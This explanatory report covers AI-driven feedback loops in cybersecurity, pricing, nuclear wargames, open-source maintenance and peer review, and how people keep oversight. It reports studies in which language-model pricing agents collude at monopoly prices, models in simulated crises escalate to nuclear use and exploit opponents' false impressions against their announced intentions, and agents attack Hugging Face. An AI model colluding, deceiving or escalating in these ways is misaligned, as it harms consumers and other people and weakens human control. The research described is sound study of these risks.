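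Sorting flaws helps a lot, because few are urgent. Of the 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025, Qualys counted only 357, or less than 1%, that attackers were using and could exploit remotely, IT Brief New Zealand reports. The US government's list identifies many of the urgent flaws for free, but only after someone has been attacked. An AI system that could predict which flaws will become urgent would be worth having. It would also have to be quick, since the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the list fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, according to Rapid7's *threat landscape report 2026* (2026).

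AI can also help with the repair, most easily when the people looking for flaws own the system. Over two weeks, AISI's engineers used several models to search a test version of their own research platform for configuration errors. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because the same teams searched for errors and fixed them, they could stop searching whenever they had enough to fix. A volunteer who maintains a free program can't control how many AI-written reports strangers send in.

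As with repeated code review, searching the same code again should turn up fewer and fewer flaws, so the loop gain should fall below 1, too low for the loop to feed itself. But developers keep adding new code, much of it now written by AI, and a patch can itself contain errors. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch fixed, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* quotes Verizon's warning that AI has cut the time defenders have before attackers exploit a known flaw "from months to mere hours". So when a defender's AI finds a flaw and the maker publishes a patch, every organisation running that software needs to install it quickly.

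Installing patches automatically, which computers could do long before language models existed, would meet much of that need. Organisations often hold back because an update can break something they depend on. AI could perhaps test updates more quickly, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk of a breakdown to accept.

### Are human defenders "doomed to fail"?

Joe Slowik, who works on alerting strategy at Dataminr, a company that sells AI-based alerts, told a security conference in June 2026 that "human-only solutions are doomed to fail". Infosecurity Magazine reports that he gave the example of React2Shell, a flaw that attackers exploited within hours. He said a team without AI might have needed days just to write a report on how to respond, while a team with AI could do it much faster.

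Slowik rejected a process that waits for a human analyst at every step, but he also said that people "will still definitely be making decisions", with AI helping them keep pace. Both can be true only if people make many of their decisions in advance, for example by choosing which machines a system may disconnect without approval. Karnik expects most companies to settle on something like this, with AI handling routine actions and human experts still handling critical ones.

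Much of the evidence from real break-ins points to problems that faster defence would not solve. In 43.9 percent of the incidents that Rapid7 handled in 2025, the attacker got in with a valid account that had no second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. Requiring that check would have stopped many of these attackers. Verizon and Google found that exploited flaws were the most common way in, at 31 and 32 percent of cases. Their findings probably differ from Rapid7's because each organisation sees different victims. Even so, Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures, and does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Verizon found that attackers mostly used AI to automate techniques that defenders already knew how to detect.

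That evidence predates the models of 2026. Even if it still holds, AI attackers can do harm by searching for known weaknesses, which are safe to neglect only while nobody looks for them. If one criminal with a set of agents can try to break into every small company in a country, many more of those companies will need the basic protections they have done without.

### Does AI favour attack or defence?

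Defenders have to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Attackers also lose little if they fail a thousand times, so cheap, unreliable tools such as today's agents suit them. The security vendors Business Standard interviewed mostly thought that attackers were ahead for now. Their businesses benefit from that view, but the reasoning is sound enough.

Defenders have advantages that may matter more over time. They can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, with full access to the source and without opposition. A good patch protects everyone who installs it against every attacker. Defenders also have far more data about normal activity on their networks, which is why Karnik thinks they could eventually gain an overall advantage.

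Defenders may also get the best models first, if AI companies restrict who can use them. AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But if the gap holds, defenders have perhaps half a year to find and fix the vulnerabilities a new model can uncover before attackers can freely download a similar one. To use that time, defenders need models that will help them, which Hugging Face could not get at first.

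Half a year is enough time to patch most machines, but not all of them. Ninety days after a critical flaw joined the US government's list, about 12 percent of affected machines in the Qualys data still had it. Roughly 15 percent of systems affected by a flaw in the file compression program WinRAR were still unpatched a year after the flaw was disclosed. Better flaw-finding will therefore probably favour defenders who install patches quickly, but favour attackers when defenders are slow to patch.

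## Can exchanges between machines escalate before people can intervene?

Attackers and defenders on computer networks respond to each other, and so do rival shops, traders and governments. If programs act for both sides, each response can trigger a larger one, and the exchange may escalate far before anyone looks at it. The two best-known examples involve much simpler programs than today's AI.

### A book about flies for $23 million

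In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Eisen described this in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database has reposted. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports that used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the only two new copies were listed at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95.

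Eisen kept checking and worked out how the sellers were setting their prices. Braverman (2011), in *Amazon's $24m book*, quotes his explanation. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

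At that rate, a price doubles about every three rounds. Ten rounds raise $2,198,177.95 to about $23.7 million, which matches the actual peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) reports that profnath noticed the price at that point.

Each seller's rule made some sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. A seller might charge 27 percent more than a rival if it has no copy of its own and plans to buy the rival's once a customer orders. But together the two rules multiplied the price by more than 1 each round, so, as with loop gain, it grew until something stopped it. This didn't require either program to be intelligent or to aim to outdo the other. If bordeebook had used 1.001 instead, the product would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have drifted slowly down.

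The exchange was also slow enough for the sellers to intervene. Either seller had more than a week to spot the problem, but nobody was watching. A $500 price ceiling in either program would have prevented the problem.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already down about 4 percent when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered most of that loss almost as quickly. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

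The May 6 flash crash was triggered by a human decision to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth roughly $4 billion in total. The seller, a large investor, used an algorithm that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The sale took 20 minutes. The investor's only previous sale of this size took five hours, with people handling part of it, according to the blog post *Causes of the May 6th “flash crash”*.

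Much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts among themselves. These firms use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The regulators called this "hot potato" volume, and it made the selling algorithm sell faster. Hardly anyone wanted to keep what it sold, although high volume usually suggests that there are plenty of willing buyers.

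This selling could feed on itself. Suppose each contract the algorithm sold changed hands another *k* times among other firms within the same minute. For each contract it sold, the algorithm would then sell 0.09 × (1 + *k*) more in the next minute. This multiplier reaches 1 when *k* is about 10. It is unclear whether it got that high on the day, but rapid trading among machines would have raised it.

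The E-Mini fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. According to extracts from the regulators' report in Mother Jones (2010), an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

The high-frequency traders may have amplified the fall without starting it. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, concluded that they did not cause the crash and had traded in the same way on the three previous trading days. There was also a shortage of buyers. While the E-Mini was falling, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000. Programs that are fairly harmless on an ordinary day can make a fall much worse when a huge order arrives.

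### From fixed rules to AI agents

The programs in both cases followed simple rules, but some of what went wrong had little to do with how capable they were. Each program reacted to the output of others, each rule looked reasonable to whoever chose it, and nobody was responsible for how the programs interacted. AI agents that bargain or set prices against each other could easily be in the same position.

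Language models differ from these earlier programs in other ways. A language model would probably recognise $2 million as an absurd price for a textbook, which the two Amazon programs could not do. It also takes seconds to respond, whereas a trading program takes a tiny fraction of a second, so people have more time to step in. On the other hand, anyone who knew the two booksellers' multipliers could have predicted the spiral with simple arithmetic. Researchers can't predict an exchange between two language models this way and have to run them to see what happens, because the models' responses depend on the wording of their instructions and can differ each time.

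### When language models set the prices

In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five firms, each run by a language model, competed to sell the same product for 365 simulated days. Each started with enough cash to buy 500 units. Every day, each firm chose a price and how much stock to buy. Simulated customers looked at three firms at random and bought from the cheapest.

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Average price as a multiple of unit cost |
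|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and the survivor then raised its price. The GPT firms followed a similar pattern. When all five Gemini firms had instructions to keep their prices above cost, bankruptcies fell to 7 percent. But when customers compared all five firms instead of three, more than 65 percent went bankrupt even with those instructions, whichever model ran the firms. Each percentage comes from only 15 firms, in three runs of five.

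Karten and colleagues compare these collapses to the Flash Crash. The comparison is loose, because an owner has much more time to step in when a price war unfolds through daily decisions. Human shopkeepers also ruin one another in price wars, and the experiment included no human firms to compare with.

Other experiments found prices that were too high. In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), two firms run by GPT-6-Luna competed in each of five markets, where full competition would lead to a price of $1.47 and a monopolist would charge $1.93. The firms settled near the monopoly price in three markets and stayed above it in the other two. Replacing one firm with a new agent raised prices further, because new agents started near the highest price they had been shown.

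Agents can reach such prices without messaging each other. In the standard version of this experiment, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reproduces, they interact only through the prices they set. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found more collusion when AI sellers could write to each other. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that AI agents ended up further from the competitive price than people do in auctions where both buyers and sellers make offers.

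So AI agents have no general tendency to spiral in one direction. Their prices may collapse, settle too high or stay reasonable, depending on the model and the rules of the market. According to the double-auction study, people normally oversee real pricing agents to some extent, and these experiments leave out that oversight.

### Nuclear crises in simulation

The most alarming results come from simulated wars. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

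In 95 percent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, for example in a limited strike on a military target. In 76 percent, at least one threatened a strategic attack on the other's cities. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and the simulation's accident rule twice turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into it. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

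GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

The rules explain some of this aggression, because they gave a model that was trying to win good reason to escalate. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Even so, when GPT-5.2 played itself in one scenario, neither side went further in 40 turns than warning that it was considering nuclear weapons.

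Nuclear use was much rarer in a large test that asked for one decision per scenario. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models a set of scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76 scenarios, each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 and 23 percent of its answers. The highest rate for nuclear use alone was 1.9 percent.

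Part of the difference is simply that a game involves many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices across the two players. If every choice had an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one such choice would be

1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 45 percent.

A rare choice can therefore become fairly likely over a long exchange, even if neither side reacts to the other. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules, the choice of models and how each side responded to its opponent.

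### Does role-play predict real behaviour?

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear crises using wargames, argue that such experiments with language models provide data about the models but very little about how people would behave in a crisis. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), they also suggest that the models escalate because published work on nuclear strategy discusses threats and resolve at length but has much less on how to back down or accept defeat, and because governments, to deter others, exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. This explanation is plausible but offers limited reassurance, since a model advising a real government would have learned from the same texts.

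Another problem is that a model may act differently outside a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) presented a nuclear decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly, so the framing produced choices that a direct question would not have.

Small changes to the prompt also changed Touchent's results a lot. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a country already certain to win against an opponent without nuclear weapons, it launched a nuclear strike in 40 percent of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 runs in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the English figure to 93 percent. GPT-5.2 launched a strike in at least 93 percent of runs in every language and scenario, so asking for a single decision does not by itself keep nuclear use rare.

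Less dramatic games show the same sensitivity. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Describing the game in terms of morality or risk significantly changed how often the models cooperated. Jensen and colleagues found that even when the wording stayed the same, five runs of an escalation prompt with the answer options shuffled all agreed only 43 percent of the time.

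These experiments show that a model's restraint in one test is weak evidence of restraint in another, particularly if the second has a deadline. They can't show how often a deployed system would escalate. None of Payne's games included a person who could step in, so they also can't show whether a person would have had time to do so.

### Why markets can call a pause

A *circuit breaker* automatically halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. In Velocity Logic, one of CME's current versions, the exchange monitors how far and how fast a price moves and whether new orders are replacing those already filled. If the price moves too fast and too few new orders arrive, the exchange stops matching buyers and sellers, typically for 2 to 10 seconds, according to the trading firm Topstep. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* explains that traders can still enter, change and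 cancel orders during the pause. The pause gives buyers a chance to return and a sensible price to form before trading resumes.

Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what has gone wrong. The pause in 2010 probably helped because it stopped the programs from reacting to one another and gave other orders time to arrive. People contributed beforehand by deciding what should trigger the pause.

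An exchange can impose such a pause because every trade in the contract passes through it and traders have to accept its rules. The pause also applies to everyone at once, so nobody gains by trading through it. Amazon has similar power over its sellers and could refuse any listing above a certain price. But a circuit breaker covers only its own market. On the day of the Flash Crash, a separate crisis hit individual shares, and US markets began testing circuit breakers for those the following month.

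### Why opponents find it harder

In a war or a cyber conflict, nobody controls both sides. Suppose two opponents each have to decide whether to pause, and the outcomes are worth this much to you:

| | Opponent pauses | Opponent continues |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 3 | 0 |
| You continue | 4 | 1 |

Whatever your opponent does, you gain a point by continuing. If your opponent faces the same choice, you both continue and get 1 point each, although you could have had 3 each by both stopping. A stock exchange avoids this problem by halting trading, so that neither side can continue.

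Opponents who expect to deal with each other for a long time can sometimes agree to pause, provided each can check whether the other has kept its word. This is hard in cyber conflict, where an intruder can stop all visible activity and remain hidden in the network. The victim may not know whom to negotiate with, as was initially the case for Hugging Face. A criminal gang that is winning also has little reason to agree to a pause.

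Accidents and bluffing make agreement harder still. In Payne's simulation, any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. At least one such accident happened in 86 percent of games. The responsible model could have explained the mistake, but some models planned to exploit the opponent's false impression instead. Gemini's actions matched its announced intentions only half the time, so an opponent would have had little reason to trust its offer to pause.

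One side can still slow an exchange by itself. The book's price grew by the product of two multipliers, so either seller could have ended the spiral by lowering its own multiplier enough. Similarly, if one country answers each hostile act with an act half as large, and its opponent answers with an act 1.5 times as large, the product is 0.75 and the exchange dies out. This works only if the opponent is reacting to the first side's actions, whereas a thief who wants a company's data will carry on regardless.

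Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. A state can make this commitment even if its opponent doesn't. An opponent can take advantage of restraint, however, as GPT-5.2's opponents did in the games without a deadline. A company under attack usually risks less by not hitting back, because it can fix the flaws in its systems and replace stolen credentials whatever the attacker does next.

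## What can meet these needs besides more AI?

Unlike a country in a crisis, which cannot make its opponent slow down, a software project can refuse work from strangers. Open-source projects publish their code, and most have long let anyone propose a change to it, known as a pull request. Preparing one used to take enough effort to put off people who weren't serious. GitHub hosts many of these projects, and its post *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* points out that AI can now generate a pull request in seconds, while reviewing one takes as much effort as before.

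The programmer Armin Ronacher argues in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that when one stage of a process becomes much faster, people have to limit the input, because a bigger queue only postpones the overflow. One project, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote in February. A long queue also wastes finished work, since the code keeps changing while a pull request waits and its author may lose interest. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from anyone it doesn't already trust, and sometimes temporarily stops accepting any contributions.

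GitHub now makes such rules easy to impose. In February 2026 it added a setting that lets projects limit pull requests to approved collaborators or turn them off (GitHub, 2026). In June it added a milder setting that caps how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once and lets projects exempt people they trust.

GitHub concedes that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, and many future maintainers presumably come from this group. Some projects try to keep a way in for newcomers. Ghostty accepts code by invitation after a discussion, and projects using a tool called Vouch admit people whom a trusted maintainer has vouched for.

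Throttling doesn't necessarily reduce AI use, either. The founder of tldraw wrote a script that closed every outside pull request, according to LeadDev. Latent Space reports that tldraw's maintainers now prefer to have their own AI agents make the changes. This lets them decide how much AI output they have to deal with.

### What happened when curl stopped paying for bug reports

curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations. From 2019 it had a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting real security flaws. The scheme paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Then people began sending in AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist, and in 2025 fewer than one report in twenty was right.

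Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, after its founder, Daniel Stenberg, had tried gentler remedies. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that he added a form asking people whether they had used AI, and that they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Those he banned could open new accounts the next day, though public shaming helped a little.

Reports fell off sharply in February. The project had also moved its reporting to a different website, though, so the missing reward may not deserve all the credit. In March it returned to the old site, still without rewards, and the reports came back in a different form. According to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, the junk had gone, but the volume was about double that of 2025 and almost every report showed signs of AI. His figures imply roughly the following, with the number of reports in 2024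 set at 100:

| | Reports | Share confirmed as security flaws | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | about 15% | about 15 |
| 2025 | 200–250 | under 5% | 12 at most |
| Spring 2026 | 400–500 | 15–16% | 60–80 |

When someone asked what curl had changed to get better reports, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the bounty was a reasonable response to junk reports, but better AI models might soon have made that unnecessary. Money can't have been the whole problem, because other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no real increase in 2025.

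Accurate reports are much harder to limit. On one day in May, curl received 18 of them, as many as it got in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. The maintainers then refused all reports throughout July. Stenberg says this may have been the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers recovered, paying customers noticed no difference, and no emergency arose. Stenberg didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause.

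The flaws were still in the code. The release of 14 October fixed 22 of them, including a serious one. Stenberg explains that curl can't dismiss the minor ones, because someone else will add a real flaw to the public catalogue if curl refuses to. So from 26 October, curl asked people to report minor flaws in public, where outsiders can help with the work. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them, which adds some risk for curl's users.

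The obvious human remedy is to hire more maintainers, and Stenberg has asked companies that rely on curl to fund them. During the July pause, only customers with support contracts could be sure of the maintainers' attention, but no company bought a new contract.

### Rationing papers

Reviewers of scientific papers are also hard to recruit. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites data from a large submission system in which people accepted 43 percent of review invitations in 2018 and 22 percent in 2024. Organisers have begun to limit what authors submit.

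For 2027, the machine learning conference ICLR allows each author at most 20 papers, only one of which may lack an author with the publication record needed to serve as a reviewer. If an author exceeds either limit, ICLR rejects the surplus at random. The limit of 20 affects few authors, since fewer than 0.2 percent exceeded it the year before. The second limit falls mostly on newcomers. In a simulation by Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, newcomers made up 29 percent of authors but led 76 percent of the blocked papers. The rule saved about 4 percent of reviewers' hours, and the papers it blocked were about as good as the rest.

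That last result follows largely from the assumption that the simulated newcomers are as able as everyone else. ICLR's records show that in 2026, papers without a qualified reviewer among their authors were accepted at about half the usual rate, even after editors had removed a quarter of them. The real rule therefore probably selects better than the simulated one. It will still keep out some excellent papers, as ICLR acknowledges, and it tempts established researchers to put their names on work they didn't do.

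A tighter limit makes authors do some of the sorting. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* considers an author who has *M* draft papers, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and may submit only the best *K*. The expected average value of the submitted papers is

1 − (*K* + 1)/(2(*M* + 1)).

With two submissions allowed, an author with four drafts submits papers worth 0.70 on average. If AI raises the number of drafts to ten, the average rises to 0.86 and reviewers still get two papers. Without the limit, they would get all ten, worth 0.50 on average. The formula assumes authors can rank their own work, which is fairly realistic. At another conference, ICML, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, a limit of two papers per lead author saved 24 percent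 of the hours but also kept out about 6 percent of the very best papers.

Fees are more flexible, because an author with three strong papers can pay for the third. Under its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI charges $100 per submission, waives the fee for authors with only one paper, and uses the proceeds to reward reviewers. But $100 is a much greater burden for a student in a poor country than for a rich laboratory. In the quota paper's model, as drafts multiply, the fee needed to hold reviewing steady can rise until it excludes some authors.

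Organisers can also ask people who submit papers to help judge them, so that the number of readers grows with the number of papers. At the ALMA observatory, scientists who apply for telescope time rank one another's short proposals in sets of ten. Over five rounds and more than 8,000 proposals, these rankings followed the same broad trends as those of expert panels. Arbuzov and colleagues propose something similar for conferences. One author of every paper would help rank short summaries of other papers, and only the top 30 percent or so would get a full review. In their simulation, this takes 3.8 hours per paper without any AI screening, compared with 6 hours now. Their plan has an AI draft the summaries, but authors could presumably write them instead. Nobody has measured how well people judge a machine learning paper from its summary, and most authors would get no written review.

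### Why one competitor may not be able to throttle alone

A limit on submissions in one place can move the work elsewhere. If a journal's new fee turns away 1,000 papers that all go to rival journals, reviewers as a whole have just as much to read. Fees reduce total reviewing only if some authors give up on a paper after fewer attempts. A cap at arXiv is harder to escape than a cap at one of several similar journals, because many researchers treat arXiv as the one place to post a paper.

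Competition makes it harder for commercial firms to release only what they can review. Suppose two companies sell rival products and each can carefully review 50 changes a week. If one stops at 50 while the other releases 100, customers see the new features straight away but may not see the faults for a year. By then, the careful company could have lost its customers. Like opponents who would both gain from a pause, each company risks falling behind if it slows down alone. curl could close for a month partly because it is free and had no sales to lose.

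Someone with authority over both sides can solve this, as a stock exchange does with a circuit breaker. A large customer could demand evidence of review from every supplier, or a law could make firms liable for faults in what they release. Attackers will ignore any such rule. Stenberg warns that they can find the same flaws with the same tools, so limiting bug reports restricts only the people who would have told the project about those flaws.

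### Signed records of where content came from

Detectors and watermarks look for traces of AI in the content itself. *Provenance* records start from the other end and let honest people show where their content came from. The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google. For a photograph, it works like this:

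1. The camera computes a *hash*, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It puts the hash into a record along with statements about the file, such as the time and the device.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that only it holds.
4. If somebody edits the picture, the editing program can add a new signed record that points back to the old one.
5. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature with a matching public key, and checks that a trusted body has vouched for that key.

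None of these steps requires AI, and checking takes a fraction of a second. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key made these statements about this exact file, but the statements could still be false. A camera can also correctly sign a photograph of a screen that shows a fake. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image it had not properly captured.

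The larger problem is that the records are often lost. They are usually stored as extra data attached to the file, and many websites drop that data when they compress an upload. Screenshots don't keep it either. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, in a description they had to open. An invisible watermark that leads back to a stored copy of the record can help, but only if the watermark survives.

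So a missing record proves almost nothing at present. If everyone expected one, the burden would shift to honest people with old cameras and to people with good reason to stay anonymous. A record can leave out the photographer's name, but a witness to police violence may not want to rely on having found the right setting.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can read. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that AI was used. Publishers of AI-written text on matters of public interest must do the same, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but generative systems already on the market by then have until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. The law should make it easier to recognise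 output from large, law-abiding companies, but it will do little about fraudsters who run open-weight models on their own computers.

### Proofs, tests and safer languages

In some fields, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. Lean is a language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Its *kernel*, the small program that does the checking, applies the same fixed logical rules to every proof, regardless of its length or whether a professor or an unreliable language model wrote it. A persuasive tone, which can sway an AI reviewer, has no effect on the result.

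But the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the theorem as written. Suppose a bank wants proof that no withdrawal can overdraw an account, and someone writes the theorem "balance minus withdrawal is never below zero" using Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Those numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 20 − 50 as 0. The theorem is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it even if a customer with $20 can still withdraw $50. So a person who understands both banking and Lean has to read the theorem, though not the proof.

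This works very well when the theorem is short and the proof is long, but most software isn't like that. A complete description of what a shopping website should do might be nearly as long as its code, and nobody has written one. Researchers reported in 2009 that the proof for seL4, an operating system core of only about 8,700 lines, had taken about 20 person-years. AI can now write much of such a proof, so formal verification may well increase the use of AI, but checking the proof doesn't require another AI.

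Checks that take less work also cover less. An automatic test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers, but it catches only the faults someone thought to look for. If an AI agent misunderstood the task, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding as its code. A type system rejects certain mistakes before the program runs, such as adding a price to a date. Facts about the outside world can also be easy to check. ICLR (2026) looked up papers' references in bibliographic databases and on the web to find ones that didn't exist. The search raised many false alarms, for instance over translated titles, so the conference had at least three people examine a flagged paper before rejecting it.

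*Memory-safe* languages, such as Rust, rule out a class of security flaws. The serious flaw that curl fixed in October was a *use-after-free*, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, where an attacker may have been able to put something else. curl is written in C, which allows this. Stenberg says a memory-safe language could probably have prevented the mistake, but he won't rewrite curl because that would be slow, introduce new faults, and exclude many of the systems it runs on. Google took the easier course of using safer languages for new code in its Android phone software. It reported that memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Although the drop took five years, it is probably the best evidence that better design can remove a need for checking altogether.

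### Asking people in person

AI made it easy for anyone to produce a good essay or application letter, but a conversation about the text can still be hard for people who don't know the subject. A student who wrote an essay can usually explain why it makes a certain argument. A teacher who asks for that explanation doesn't have to prove that the student used AI, and a student who used AI but understands the result can pass.

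The main drawback of oral exams is the time they take. Examining 300 students for 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, not counting scheduling. Oral exams also disadvantage students who are nervous, have a speech impairment or are working in a second language. An exam written by hand under supervision avoids some of these problems and takes much less staff time, but it can't test the kind of research that takes weeks. In late 2025, two instructors at New York University had an AI voice agent conduct oral exams with 36 students, for about $15 in total. They used AI to meet a need that AI had created because it was cheaper than having people do it.

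In hiring, whether interviews are worth the time depends on the job. For one of the coding jobs that Galdin and Silbert studied, half-hour interviews with the 17 or so applicants whom the employer seriously considered would take more than eight hours. That is far too long for a task worth $250 at most, but reasonable for a permanent post. Google, for example, has brought back at least one in-person round for some jobs. In-person interviews are harder for applicants who live far away or can't easily take a day off, and an employer with thousands of applicants still needs some way to choose whom to meet.

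### Where the alternatives run out

Most needs in publishing, education and hiring can be met without more AI. Publishers, schools and employers can limit submissions, require submitters to help review them, or talk to people. The main objections are that this costs money and treats some newcomers unfairly. Unwanted contributions to software can also be handled without more AI. For mathematics and small critical programs, a proof checker is better than an AI reviewer, provided a person can read the theorem.

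Two needs have no comparably good answer. One is recognising AI content when people want to hide that AI made it. Signed records help only those who choose to sign, and AI detectors don't fully meet the need either. The other is finding and fixing flaws in the vast amount of existing software while attackers use AI to search it. Safer languages protect mainly new code, and a maintainer who stops reading reports leaves the flaws in place. More paid maintainers would help a great deal to fix flaws, but they would probably still want AI to find them before attackers do.

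## Are people leaving these loops or changing their place in them?

When AI takes over people's work, they may lose more than the work itself. Suppose a bank gives an AI agent to the programmer who maintains its payment software. Once the agent writes the code, she has lost that task. If she stops following how the software works, she also loses her understanding of it. If the agent's changes go live without anyone's approval, she has lost the authority to decide. She may also lose the practical ability to stop the process, perhaps because the bank can no longer handle payments without the agent, or because she learns of a mistake only after the money has gone.

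Any of these can happen without the others. An airline pilot with an autopilot has handed over much of the flying, but still understands it and can take over. A manager who approves code she can't read has authority over it but doesn't understand it.

In most of the cases described so far, AI has taken over tasks faster than people have given up formal authority. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, AI tools came to review more changes than people did, but people still reviewed about two-thirds of them. The AI reviews at AAAI-26 carried no vote, and Anthropic's review product left approval to people at launch. StrongDM is an exception because it forbids human review of its code.

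People's ability to stop these loops has depended largely on whether anybody was paying attention. The curl maintainers closed their project to reports for a month. Either bookseller could have ended the price spiral on any day, and OpenAI could have shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but nobody noticed in time.

People who keep formal authority usually hold it in one of two ways. A *human in the loop* must approve each action, while a *human on the loop* watches the process and can step in. Both are much less effective if the person no longer understands the work.

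### How closely people still read the code

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked for signs of declining attention in public AI projects from 224 organisations. They compared changes merged in early 2024 with changes from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a change as AI-assisted if it carried a label such as "Generated with Claude Code", came from a coding agent's own account, or had a branch name of the kind that AI tools assign. This method misses code that a developer copied from a chatbot, for example, so the true share of AI-assisted changes in spring 2026 was surely higher than the 17 percent it identified.

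| | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
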